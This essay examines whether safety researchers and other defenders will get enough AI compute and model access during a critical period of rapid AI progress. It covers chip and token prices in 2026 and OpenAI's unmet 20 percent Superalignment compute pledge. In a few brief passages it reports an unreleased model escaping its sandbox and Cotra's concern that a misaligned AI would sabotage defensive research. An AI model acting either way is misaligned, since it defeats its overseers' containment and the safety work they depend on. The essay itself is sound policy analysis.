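# Scarcity of AI labor for defense during the critical period of AI development

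## The plan to let stronger AI do the defensive work, and what it assumes

AI labor is the useful work that AI systems do, such as writing code, running experiments or searching software for security flaws. *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, urges people to try extremely hard to turn this labor toward safety. The largest AI developers plan to use AI systems for defensive work, meaning work that lowers the danger from advanced AI, such as alignment research (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend), fixing software flaws and preparing for pandemics. They expect to do much of this work later, with better models than exist today. Whether defenders will have the labor then depends on whether they have enough chips to run those models and permission to use them.

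AI labor requires compute, the computing power that AI chips supply. Every AI worker uses compute for inference, which means running a trained model, for as long as it works. Many also use compute to train models or test research ideas. For example, researchers at Anthropic built "automated alignment researchers" out of the model Claude Opus 4.8, each assigned to correct one kind of bad behavior in another model. Such an agent searches the literature, proposes a method, trains the other model for about 30 minutes on an H200 (a data-center chip), checks the score and tries again. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day by mid-August 2026, at the prices outside customers pay, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000.

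Permission matters because developers keep the parameters of their best models (the numbers that make up the trained system) private. Outsiders send requests over the internet, and the developer decides who may do so, at what price and for what purposes. Even a health ministry with plenty of chips could not run the latest Claude or GPT model on them without the developer's consent. Open-weight models are the exception, because anyone can download their parameters.

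The plans focus on the critical period, the months or years when AI greatly speeds up research, including AI research, but is not yet beyond human control. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who then advised the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), calls it "crunch time". In an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization that runs a podcast, she said that during this period, ten or more years of ordinary AI progress might happen in a year or two, or even six months. She thought that by default the world might have about twelve months between the automation of AI research and the arrival of systems that could easily take over. She would much prefer ten years or more.

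Claude "led" about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). This means Claude did most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervised. None of the measured work was fully autonomous, and a Claude model assigned these levels. At OpenAI, agents put in 3.1 workdays for every human workday by mid-August, but people still had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. Outsiders may struggle to tell when the critical period has begun. The evaluation group METR got unusually deep access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

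### What the developers intend

OpenAI put forward an early version of the plan in 2023, when it set up a "Superalignment" team under Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever. The team gave itself four years to build a trustworthy AI system about as good at alignment research as a person and then use that system to solve the rest of the problem. Leike discussed the plan in the AXRP podcast episode *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023).

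Leike kept the idea after moving to Anthropic. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) concedes that aligning a system far smarter than people might be extremely difficult, but argues that people need not do it directly. They need a model that matches them at alignment research and that they can trust to do it well. He reasons that if humans could in principle find the solution, a human-level automated researcher could too. People could still read and check its work, since alignment research is their own field.

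OpenAI's current version of the plan is broader. The company wrote in September 2026 that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher, and that more capable systems could help secure critical infrastructure and defend against dangerous agents. In *An Alien Mind*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), calls the need for such defensive systems the strongest argument he sees for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. He also writes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Cotra includes Google DeepMind as well. She told 80,000 Hours that the stated safety plans of all three companies give AI a growing part in making later AI safe, though some are more explicit than others about a distinct critical period.

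The plan stems from a worry that there are too few human researchers. Carlsmith, in *video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, allows that alignment might be easy, but argues that if it takes a lot of labor, people may need that labor fast, and human researchers are slow and few.

The obvious objection is that the plan is circular. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, criticizes Pachocki for answering the dangers of powerful AI with more powerful AI. Cotra does not think circularity defeats the plan, since police could use cars just as criminals could. She worries more that a misaligned AI would have reason to do bad work on anything that makes a takeover harder, including both biodefense and alignment. Developers would then have to check everything, which is slow, or stop checking, which gives the AI the power they feared. She also notes that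 AI systems might become superb at AI research while still poor at everything else. A large literature covers these serious problems. The supply of labor is a separate problem that would remain even if every model were trustworthy and good at the job.

### The case for waiting

If AI labor is improving fast, a defender with a fixed budget has a strong reason to hold on to it. Let *B* be the budget, *p* the price of an hour of chip time and *q* the useful work that a model gets done in that hour. The defender obtains

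*W* = (*B* / *p*) × *q*.

Suppose, for illustration, that *q* doubles every six months and *p* stays constant. After two years, the same money buys sixteen times as much work, so a job that costs $1 million today would cost $62,500. Anyone paying the higher price needs a good reason not to wait.

There is good evidence that *q* is rising. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that the length of the tasks AI models can complete reliably has been doubling about every four months. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes; two years later, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take a person twelve hours. Anthropic also gives each new model the same exercise of speeding up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in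 April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. These speedups depend heavily on how slow the starting code is, so the comparison between models is more informative than the 52-fold figure.

One of the company's experiments was on a safety research question, whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Success was the share of a performance gap recovered, from zero for a result no better than the weak supervisor alone to 100 percent for one equal to a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23 percent in a week. A team of Claude agents recovered 97 percent over 800 hours of combined work, for roughly $18,000 in compute, or only about $22 an hour. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

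Another case from the same report illustrates the argument for patience more clearly. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of software errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a human would have needed four years to do this. By that estimate, someone who started the job by hand in April 2022 would have finished at about the same time as Claude and been paid four years of salary.

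Two further considerations favor waiting. *AI Tools for Existential Security*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, advises people to plan for a world with abundant cognition, in which some of today's work may become obsolete. Cotra points out that systems good at AI research could use some of that skill to fix their own weaknesses, so a model weak at biodefense at the start of the critical period might become good at it soon after. She would still start now on work with long lead times, such as stockpiling protective equipment. But the case for waiting is hard to dismiss for research that is mostly thinking and coding.

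However, nearly all of this evidence concerns *q*, how much a model can do in an hour of chip time. Little of it helps a defender predict what that hour will cost during the critical period or who will be allowed to buy it.

### How the labor can fail to arrive

The plan implicitly assumes that defenders will still get AI labor on roughly today's terms once it has become far more valuable. This assumption can fail in three ways.

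**The developer may give the compute to other uses.** Safety teams inside a company usually get an allocation of compute rather than buying it on a market, and they compete for it with customers and capability research. Cotra considers safety teams losing this competition the most likely way for the plan to fail, ahead of alignment proving too hard. The companies would be under tremendous pressure from rivals just when the plan asks them to divert effort. Large corporations also struggle to change direction abruptly, so she hopes the share of internal inference spent on safety will grow steadily beforehand. According to the episode summary by 80000_Hours (2026), in *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan*, none of the companies had said what fraction of their AI labor they would redirect.

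A small episode at OpenAI suggests where compute goes when nobody redirects it. In August 2026 the company restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments. Over the following week, in the training jobs that OpenAI analyzed, the number of chips used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent. Work on other models absorbed about 85 percent of the freed compute, and some of that work may have been on safety. OpenAI took this to mean that compute under new controls "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses within the research enterprise". Cotra fears roughly the same thing on a larger scale.

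**The price of compute may rise to its opportunity cost**, which is what the compute would have earned or achieved in its best other use. A developer that can spend a chip-hour on training its next model has no commercial reason to sell that hour for less than the training is worth to it. During the critical period, that training could be worth a great deal. In the scenario where AI systems build their own successors, Anthropic expects the pace of progress to depend entirely on the availability of compute and on gains in efficiency. Every hour sold to an outsider would then slow the seller's own progress.

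This invalidates the simple calculation above, because *p* and *q* are linked. The same improvement that makes an hour of AI labor more useful for designing vaccines also makes it more useful for designing the next model. If *q* and *p* both rise sixteenfold, a defender who waited two years has lost that time and gained nothing. Cotra considers high prices the more tractable problem for an outside funder, who could hedge by owning assets that gain value when compute becomes more expensive.

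**Outsiders may be refused access to the model, however much they can pay.** A company well ahead of its rivals could keep its best system for internal use and sell a weaker one that is just good enough to beat the competition. In *AI 2027*, a well-known fictional scenario of rapid AI progress, the leading company does this. The company gives up some profit, but it keeps its secrets and can use its strongest system to help develop the next one.

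How likely developers are to withhold AI labor depends on how close the race between them is. In October 2025, Cotra guessed that the leading companies would be within about a month of each other at the start of the critical period, and that anyone who could afford AI labor would be able to buy it. A developer with rivals close behind and investors asking for earnings would find it hard to withhold its product. Cotra was much less sure what would happen after that. If companies grow faster as they get larger, a small lead would become a large one, and the leader would need customers less and less.

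### A hundred workers out of a hundred thousand

Cotra gave 80,000 Hours an example of the first failure, in which a company has AI labor equal to 100,000 very capable people, but perhaps 100 of them work on safety. The company could truthfully report that it was using AI to make AI safe, even though only about one worker in a thousand was doing that work.

She meant the numbers as an example, and actual shares have been higher. Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6 percent of its AI research and development compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes (*Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). But a share of compute is a poor measure of effort, because safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training does.

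Cotra herself raised the first reply, which is that a hundred tireless experts may still provide more safety labor than the company ever had when it relied on people. On this view, the amount of defensive work done matters, not the share of labor assigned to it, and even a small share of a very large workforce can do a lot.

The reply holds for some jobs. The software that runs a power grid has a finite number of flaws, and a hundred workers who can find and fix them will eventually fix them all, whatever the other 99,900 are doing. A limit that Cotra describes elsewhere in the interview also gives the reply some support. Deep theoretical problems often need several insights, each building on the last, so a hundred AI workers in parallel may all wait for the same next step. Where that is true, the ten-thousandth safety researcher adds little, and giving safety a small share of the AI workers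 does less harm than it appears to.

Alignment research is different because the other 99,900 workers keep creating more of it to do. Each new generation of models may need new methods and tests. If a company with 50 human safety researchers adds 100 AI ones of equal ability, its safety labor triples. But if AI progress also becomes ten times as fast, the company has less than a third as much safety labor for each step forward as it had before. Cotra answered the reply along these lines, saying that a hundred is "not that much compared to how quickly things are going".

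The reply does not apply to people outside the company. The hundred workers belong to the developer and work on whatever it considers a safety problem. A hospital network that cannot afford the model, or a government agency that is not allowed to use it, still has only its human staff.

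## The compute market of 2026: is AI labor getting cheaper or scarcer?

Developers sell AI labor to outsiders by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. Cloud companies rent out the underlying chips by the hour. In late November, Phillips (2026) reported in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that chip rents had risen over the year while token prices had fallen. Defenders would conclude that waiting was safe if they watched only token prices, but would worry if they watched only chip rents.

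### The price of a fixed ability and the price of the best model

Part of the confusion comes from the word "cheaper", which can refer to the price of a fixed level of ability, such as a certain score on a certain test. That price falls very fast. Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, found that the cost of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance out of smaller models, which need less computing for each token.

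A buyer who needs the best current model pays much more than one who can use a model about eight months behind. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla, May 2026) compares the prices of two models in spring 2026. Kimi K2.6, then the most capable open-weight model on Epoch AI's capability index, cost $4 per million output tokens, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost $30, or 7.5 times as much. Kimi was about as capable as GPT-5 had been in August 2025.

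Some defensive work, such as translating public health advice, gets no harder when other people have better models. But when defenders search software for security flaws, an attacker with the newest model may find flaws that last year's model misses, so the relevant price for that kind of work is the higher price of the newest models.

The bill also depends on how many tokens a job takes, and people now give models much longer jobs. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. Some Apple engineers could reportedly spend up to $300 a day on tokens. Epoch AI calculates that $300 buys about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7, or about 25 million from Kimi K2.6.

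Long jobs also take more chip time per token. A model first processes its whole input at once and stores the intermediate results in memory. It then writes its answer one token at a time, and for every token the chips must read the model's parameters and those stored results again. An agent halfway through a large programming task has a long history of files, commands and error messages, so the chips have a lot to read for each token. Emberson and Sevilla estimated how much output all the GB200 and GB300 chips in the world at the end of 2025 (Nvidia's newest, from its Blackwell generation) could produce running Kimi K2.6. With 8,000 tokens of input per request, the chips could produce around 20 billion tokens of output a second. Making the input 16 times as long, or 128,000 tokens, would cut that by a factor of 40, to about 500 million.

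The average token price can therefore fall in a year when a defender's bill goes up, because buyers may have switched to smaller models or the jobs may have grown. Emberson and Sevilla expected demand to push up the price of tokens from large models. No such rise had appeared in average prices by early December, when token prices were falling while chip rents kept rising, according to 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), a market summary on a Chinese financial site. If that gap lasts, companies that rent chips to sell tokens must become more efficient, charge more or lose money.

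### Chip rents, sold-out clouds and usage limits

The price of renting Nvidia's older H100 chip on a one-year contract rose almost 40 percent, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Until late 2025, most people in the industry had expected it to fall as Blackwell chips arrived. These figures come from SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, which draws on a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers. SemiAnalysis also sells price data and arranges some of the deals, so its more dramatic anecdotes deserve some caution, but other sources also show prices rising.

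GPU rents kept rising through the autumn. According to IntuitionLabs, Amazon's prepaid rate for an H100 rose from $5.19 to $5.97 an hour between August and October 2026, and the rate at Runpod, a smaller cloud company, rose from $3.29 to $3.99. *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, gives two price indexes for the newer B200. Ornn's rose from $6.38 to $8.92 an hour in three months, and SemiAnalysis's rose from $5.52 to $6.62. The indexes differ in both the price and the size of the increase, so a funder should not plan around any single figure.

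From May to November 2026, the rent of a B200 rose 28 percent without a long commitment, 22 percent on 12-month contracts and only 14 percent on 24-month contracts, according to data from the index firm Silicon Data in 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. The price of a two-year contract reflects what buyers and sellers expect over those two years, so the smaller increase suggests that they thought some of the shortage would pass. If they had expected chip time to become far more valuable by 2028, the longest contracts should have risen the most.

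Rental prices for older chips have fallen or risen less than those for the newest chips. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks the posted prices of 75 providers. From October 2024 to November 2026, the median hourly price for chips released between 2020 and 2023 rose from $1.35 to $1.60, while the median for the oldest group fell from $1.77 to $1.06. The median for the newest group rose from $2.12 to $5.45, but the mix of chips listed changes from month to month, so this partly compares different chips. A defender whose model runs well on old hardware may not have faced a shortage.

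Posted prices also don't always reflect chip shortages. A cloud company that rents chips on demand usually keeps its price fixed for months, so when demand jumps, the chips run out before the price changes. In early 2026 SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100 or H200 chips, a small order, and half the providers it asked had none left. Some large cloud companies had stopped renting out single servers. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

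Developers ration in a similar way. Anthropic reduced its customers' quotas during peak hours and gave them incentives to work at other times, which Emberson and Sevilla took as a sign that a shortage was near or had already begun. Customers who pay a flat monthly fee then get less labor at the same official price. Defenders can run some jobs at night, such as routine scans of old code, but a hospital under attack during peak hours can't wait.

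### How fast the supply is growing

Chip production kept growing throughout this period. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Some signs point to a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant, and they appeared while Nvidia was between two generations of chips. Individual suppliers can still grow abruptly. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped computing power equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, double the second quarter's total, according to Epoch AI.

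The capacity to run AI agents has grown even faster, rising 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026 while raw computing capacity rose 2.6-fold. Newer chips account for much of the difference because they read from memory much faster, and memory speed often limits how quickly an agent with a long history can work. This helps anyone who wants AI labor, since agents do most of the work that the developers' safety plans rely on.

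A memory shortage also kept servers off the rental market just as demand was picking up. In the first quarter of 2026, SemiAnalysis expected contract prices for two common kinds of memory chip to reach about four and five times their level of a year earlier. Server manufacturers, worried about their margins, raised the price of AI servers by more than the extra memory cost them. Some cloud companies then delayed or abandoned planned clusters of chips that would no longer earn enough. SemiAnalysis also found tight supplies of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use, and limited capacity on the most advanced production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of these chips.

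### Why more capacity can leave a buyer with less

Demand appears to have grown faster than any of these measures of supply. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size grows about 3.4-fold a year. The number of tokens processed has been growing about tenfold a year at Google and, by one estimate, across all providers. Emberson and Sevilla also estimate that the world's software engineers would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second if those who use AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Apple or Meta. The Blackwell chips of late 2025 could supply about 500 million a second for long programming jobs.

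The richest buyers' spending is also growing fast. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Its spending has been quadrupling every year, and OpenAI's has been tripling.

In any given month the number of working chips is more or less fixed, since data centers take a long time to build. If buyers want more chip time than there is, the price rises until only those who earn the most from each hour remain. SemiAnalysis argues that if AI tools return five to ten times what they cost, rental prices can rise a long way before they put many customers off. This leaves defenders in a weak position. A charity that fixes a flaw in widely used software may save other people millions of dollars, but it collects none of that money and cannot use it to bid for chip time.

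Suppose 1,000 chip-hours are for sale each day. Rival buyers spend $990 and a defender spends $10, so the price is $1 an hour and the defender gets 10 hours. Later, capacity has grown fourfold and the rivals' spending has grown eightfold, but the defender's budget is still $10.

| | At first | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity (chip-hours a day) | 1,000 | 4,000 | 4 times |
| Rivals' spending | $990 | $7,920 | 8 times |
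| Defender's budget | $10 | $10 | none |
| Price of a chip-hour | $1.00 | $1.98 | about double |
| Defender's chip-hours | 10 | about 5 | about half |
| Defender's share of capacity | 1% | 0.13% | about an eighth |

The world has four times as much compute as before, while the defender has half as much. Better models may make up for the defender's loss. If each hour of compute now produces twice as much useful work, the defender gets about the same amount done as before, and if it produces four times as much, the defender gets twice as much done. But the rivals' compute becomes more productive too, so the defender's share of all the work still falls to an eighth of what it was. This hurts alignment research more than a job that can be finished, because the amount of alignment research needed grows as the rivals advance.

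The example assumes that rivals spend the same total whatever the price. They may cut back less than this implies when the price rises. If the price had to quadruple before they halved their purchases, an hour would cost $4 and the defender would get 2.5 hours. Alternatively, sellers could keep the price at $1 and fill about half of every order. The defender would again get about 5 hours, with $5 left over that it couldn't use to buy more.

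Sellers tend to favor large, long-term orders. The leading developers sign contracts for four or five years, often for 24,000 chips or more. They also tend to renew their contracts on older chips, which keeps those chips off the open market. Smaller AI companies have begun to seek terms of more than four years too, and some agree to pay over a fifth of the price in advance. Everyone else chooses from what is left. A defender who arrives during a shortage with a grant for six months of chip time is likely to be among the last served.

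The 2026 market was much milder than the example. The price of twelve-month B200 contracts rose 22 percent in half a year, so a fixed budget bought about 18 percent fewer hours. The price of a given level of AI ability fell by far more than enough to make up for that loss. The modest rise in contract prices is also a reason to doubt that demand for large models grew tenfold. Token counts do not distinguish large models from small ones, and much of the growth probably came from small models that need little compute. The eightfold jump in rival demand describes 2026 less well than the critical period, when developers may want every available chip for their own AI researchers.

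### The compute that the leading developers do not use

The strongest evidence against a coming shortage is that the companies most likely to outbid a defender still use less than half of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for December 2025, measured in H100 equivalents: about 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's AI lab and 0.6 million for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. These add up to roughly 6.1 million. The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are especially uncertain because outsiders do not know how the parent companies divide their chips.

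The world total is uncertain too. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), about 16 million H100 equivalents were operating at the end of 2025 if new chips take one quarter to install, or about 12 million if they take two. The five developers' share would then be 38 or 51 percent. Epoch AI thinks it was probably under half, with OpenAI and Anthropic together at 15 to 20 percent. Most of the remaining chips are already in use, for example to choose what appears in Instagram feeds, run smaller companies' models or serve cloud customers. Their owners could still rent them to someone else at the right price.

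This reserve may not last. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic started with 20 percent of the world's compute and their share grew by a third each year, it would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 percent within five. Epoch also considers these two companies the most likely cause of the roughly 30 percent rise in chip rental prices in the first months of 2026.

For now, however, owners compete to rent out their chips, even to direct rivals. In spring 2026, xAI agreed to rent Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. A company that cared only about winning the race would have kept those chips from a competitor. Google has also become a customer of SpaceX.

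By late November there were signs of an oversupply of compute. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply". In The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, brokers said some AI startups were quietly trying to rent out servers they no longer needed. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that SpaceX had cut its rent for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11 and that Anthropic had returned chips. New restrictions on Chinese companies' remote use of Nvidia chips were freeing up more chips.

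The index firms saw much less of a change. Ornn's head of markets told TechCrunch that the restrictions had caused a single dip in on-demand rents, and one cloud company's chief executive guessed that about a gigawatt of compute would return to the market, which he thought too little to cause a serious glut, according to Сизов. But these indexes may lag the market, since SemiAnalysis notes that posted prices often change only after private contracts do. 中财网 also reported early signs that token use was growing more slowly and that manufacturers might soon ship more chips than data centers could install.

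A glut would help defenders directly, because they could rent the chips that startups no longer need and run open-weight models on them. The best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), although by October the gap in cybersecurity was six to seven months.

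## OpenAI's promise of 20 percent of its compute for safety

A safety team inside an AI company usually depends more on how the company divides its own compute than on the rental market. On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in *Introducing Superalignment* and committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people.

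The team's plan to automate alignment research would take "vast amounts of compute" once the automated researcher existed, and the earlier experiments would need compute too. The team intended to automate the search for bad behavior, use AI systems to help judge other systems' work, and deliberately train misaligned models to check that its tests would catch them. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote at the time that 20 percent of compute "is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

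### The refused requests

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, ten months after announcing it. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune article, reconstructs what happened to the compute from about six anonymous sources who knew the team's work.

The sources said the team never received the promised compute. It got a much smaller amount through OpenAI's ordinary compute budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Researchers who needed more between budget meetings could ask for "flex" compute, but executives routinely turned down the Superalignment team's requests, even though its total never came close to 20 percent. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and the sources said Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, helped make the decisions. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Fortune.

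The team still got some research done. In December 2023 it published experiments on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, a problem that Anthropic later gave to its Claude agents. One source said that the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Sutskever and Leike both left in mid-May. Leike wrote publicly that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes been "struggling for compute". His complaint is better evidence than an anonymous account because he signed it, but he gave no figures. OpenAI reassigned the rest of the roughly 25-person team and said it was redistributing their work across the company, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024).

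According to a summary by Tech Brew, The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the team had received only about 1 to 2 percent of the company's compute, on its oldest hardware. Old chips do less work per hour than new ones, so if the figure counts chips, it overstates the team's share of the company's computing power.

### Was the compute for the team or for the company?

In July 2024 five US senators asked OpenAI whether and how it would honor the commitment and, if it would not, what percentage of its compute went to safety research (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). According to NDTV, OpenAI replied that it would uphold its promise over multiple years. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote on August 1 that the commitment was to "safety efforts across the entire company". If so, the team's small allocation did not break the promise, because safety work by other teams also counted.

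The 2023 announcement supports part of this reply. OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected many teams to contribute. But it promised the compute for aligning superintelligence, and it separately listed its existing work on the safety of current models, misuse, bias and disinformation, which would continue. OpenAI could therefore fairly count another team's chips if that team was studying how to control AI smarter than people. Altman's wording would also let it count chips used to make ChatGPT's answers less biased, which is much harder to justify.

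### A fixed amount in a growing company

The words "secured to date" mattered at least as much as the choice of team. They tied the promise to the compute that OpenAI had in July 2023, and the company was growing fast. If total compute multiplies by *g* every year, then after *t* years the promised amount is

share of all compute = 20% / *g*<sup>*t*</sup>.

The table sets OpenAI's compute in July 2023 at 100 units, so the promise is always worth 20 units.

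| Years after the promise | Total if compute triples yearly | Share promised to safety | Share if compute quadruples yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 300 | 6.7% | 5% |
| 2 | 900 | 2.2% | 1.3% |
| 3 | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.3% |

The assumed tripling is close to what happened. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar (2026), puts the company's compute at 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Newer chips do more computing per watt, so computing power grew faster than electrical power. Epoch AI converts the same figures into about 100,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, or roughly fourfold growth a year.

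Estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) imply that OpenAI's compute grew about 4.5-fold in 2025 based on electrical power, or about 3.2-fold based on its reported cloud spending. Both rates are above three, so the promised compute probably shrank as a share of OpenAI's total faster than the tripling column shows.

A fifth of the compute that OpenAI had at the end of 2023 would be about 20,000 H100 equivalents. That would have been 5 percent of its compute at the end of 2024 and 1.2 percent at the end of 2025. If the total quadruples again in 2026, as Epoch AI thought likely in May, the share will fall to about 0.3 percent by the end of the year. OpenAI presumably had fewer working chips in July 2023 than in December, which would make all these shares smaller. But the compute it had "secured" might have included chips it had ordered but not yet received, which would make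 them larger.

Twenty thousand H100 equivalents is still a lot of compute. Divided among 25 people, it comes to 800 each, and a team could do serious research with that even if the rest of the company had a hundred times as much. But as with Cotra's hundred AI safety workers, the rest of the company would keep creating more alignment work for the team.

Few people seem to have noticed that the promise covered a fixed amount of compute. The South China Morning Post left out "to date" and wrote of compute that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years". The senators asked about 20 percent of "its computing resources". Altman's post also left out the date, although OpenAI's letter to the senators still referred to compute it had already secured. By the end of 2025, a fifth of all OpenAI's compute would have been about 340,000 H100 equivalents, 17 times a fifth of the 2023 total.

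### What the promise left open

The promise also lacked a schedule. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it would get 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or perhaps 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

If OpenAI's compute tripled every year, its total would have grown about 2.5-fold by the time the team ended. Twenty percent of the 2023 amount would then have been 8 percent of the total, and 5 percent would have been 2 percent. The New Yorker's figure of 1 to 2 percent of the total is at most a quarter of what the first schedule required by then, but it may be close to what the second required. Under the third schedule, OpenAI was not behind, and it has until July 2027 to deliver the rest.

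Delivering most of the compute late would have suited the company, because by then the same chips would have been a tiny part of its total. It might also have helped the research, if later models could do much more with each chip. But the team had set itself four years to solve the problem, and compute that arrived in the fourth year would have left little time to use it. Without a schedule, the team could not plan long experiments or show that refusing a request for compute had broken the promise.

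OpenAI also did not define what would count as safety work once it extended the promise to the whole company. In August 2026 it said that new safety monitoring added about 20 percent to its compute use, according to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). If that overhead applied to everything OpenAI does, monitoring would take up 20 of every 120 chips in use, or about 17 percent. The company could therefore come close to a 20 percent safety share without running any alignment experiments. Monitoring is useful defensive work, but it mainly protects against the models a company already has.

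Finally, no outsider could check whether OpenAI kept the promise. An auditor would have needed OpenAI's July 2023 compute total in a stated unit, such as chip-hours, a list of the projects that counted, and a record of what each had used. In its answer to the senators, OpenAI gave no figure for what it had delivered so far. Anthropic's 2026 estimate of about 6 percent was at least stated as a share of its research and development compute. Newer proposals for binding shares have the same problem, because a company that chooses what to count can meet almost any percentage.

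### Why the promise did not secure the compute

A promise of future compute costs a company little until an executive has to give a safety team chips that another team wants. By Friar's figures, OpenAI's annualized revenue was $2 billion in 2023, when it had 0.2 gigawatts of compute, and more than $20 billion in 2025, when it had about 1.9, or around $10 billion per gigawatt in both years. At this rate, a fifth of the 2023 compute corresponded to about $400 million of revenue a year. This is an average over all compute, including research, so the opportunity cost could have been higher or lower. But Friar writes that more compute in those years would have brought in customers and revenue faster, so OpenAI had good commercial uses for any chips it kept from the team.

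Despite the promise, the team still had to win its compute every quarter. Kahn's sources said that Sutskever was the only member with enough political capital to argue for it successfully. In November 2023 Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, voted to fire Altman. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever never went back to work at the company.

Five sources said the team's problems with compute got worse after that, and another said they had existed from the start. Both may be true, but they suggest different lessons for other companies. If most of the trouble came from the board fight, a developer without such a fight might treat its safety team much better. If the team was already short of compute when a cofounder was there to argue for it, the promise was too weak.

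The refusals may also have reflected executives' views about which safety research was useful. After the resignations, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that safety work needed "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. Kahn took this to mean much more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on future ones. If so, executives might have refused the team's requests even with chips to spare, and the case would be weaker evidence that safety lost compute to customers and capability research. Fortune did not report where the refused compute went.

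One company's history also cannot show how often such promises fail. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have different leaders and finances, and OpenAI acted differently two years later. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August 2026, OpenAI paused some frontier training and moved resources toward safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it). So the company was willing to give up some capability research once it had seen a model escape. The Superalignment team had been asking for compute to study systems that did not exist yet, and it had no such incident to cite when executives set the quarterly budget.

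## How leading developers divided their compute in 2026

Three years after OpenAI's pledge, Anthropic published the kind of figure that the senators had asked OpenAI for. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, posted on September 17, 2026, estimates that the company spent about 6 percent of its research compute on safety in the week of July 13 to 20. It also covers how much of the company's research is done by AI systems and how well the company oversees its AI agents. Anthropic included compute partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). If developers agreed to slow down together, outsiders could check how they used their chips more easily than what their researchers were thinking.

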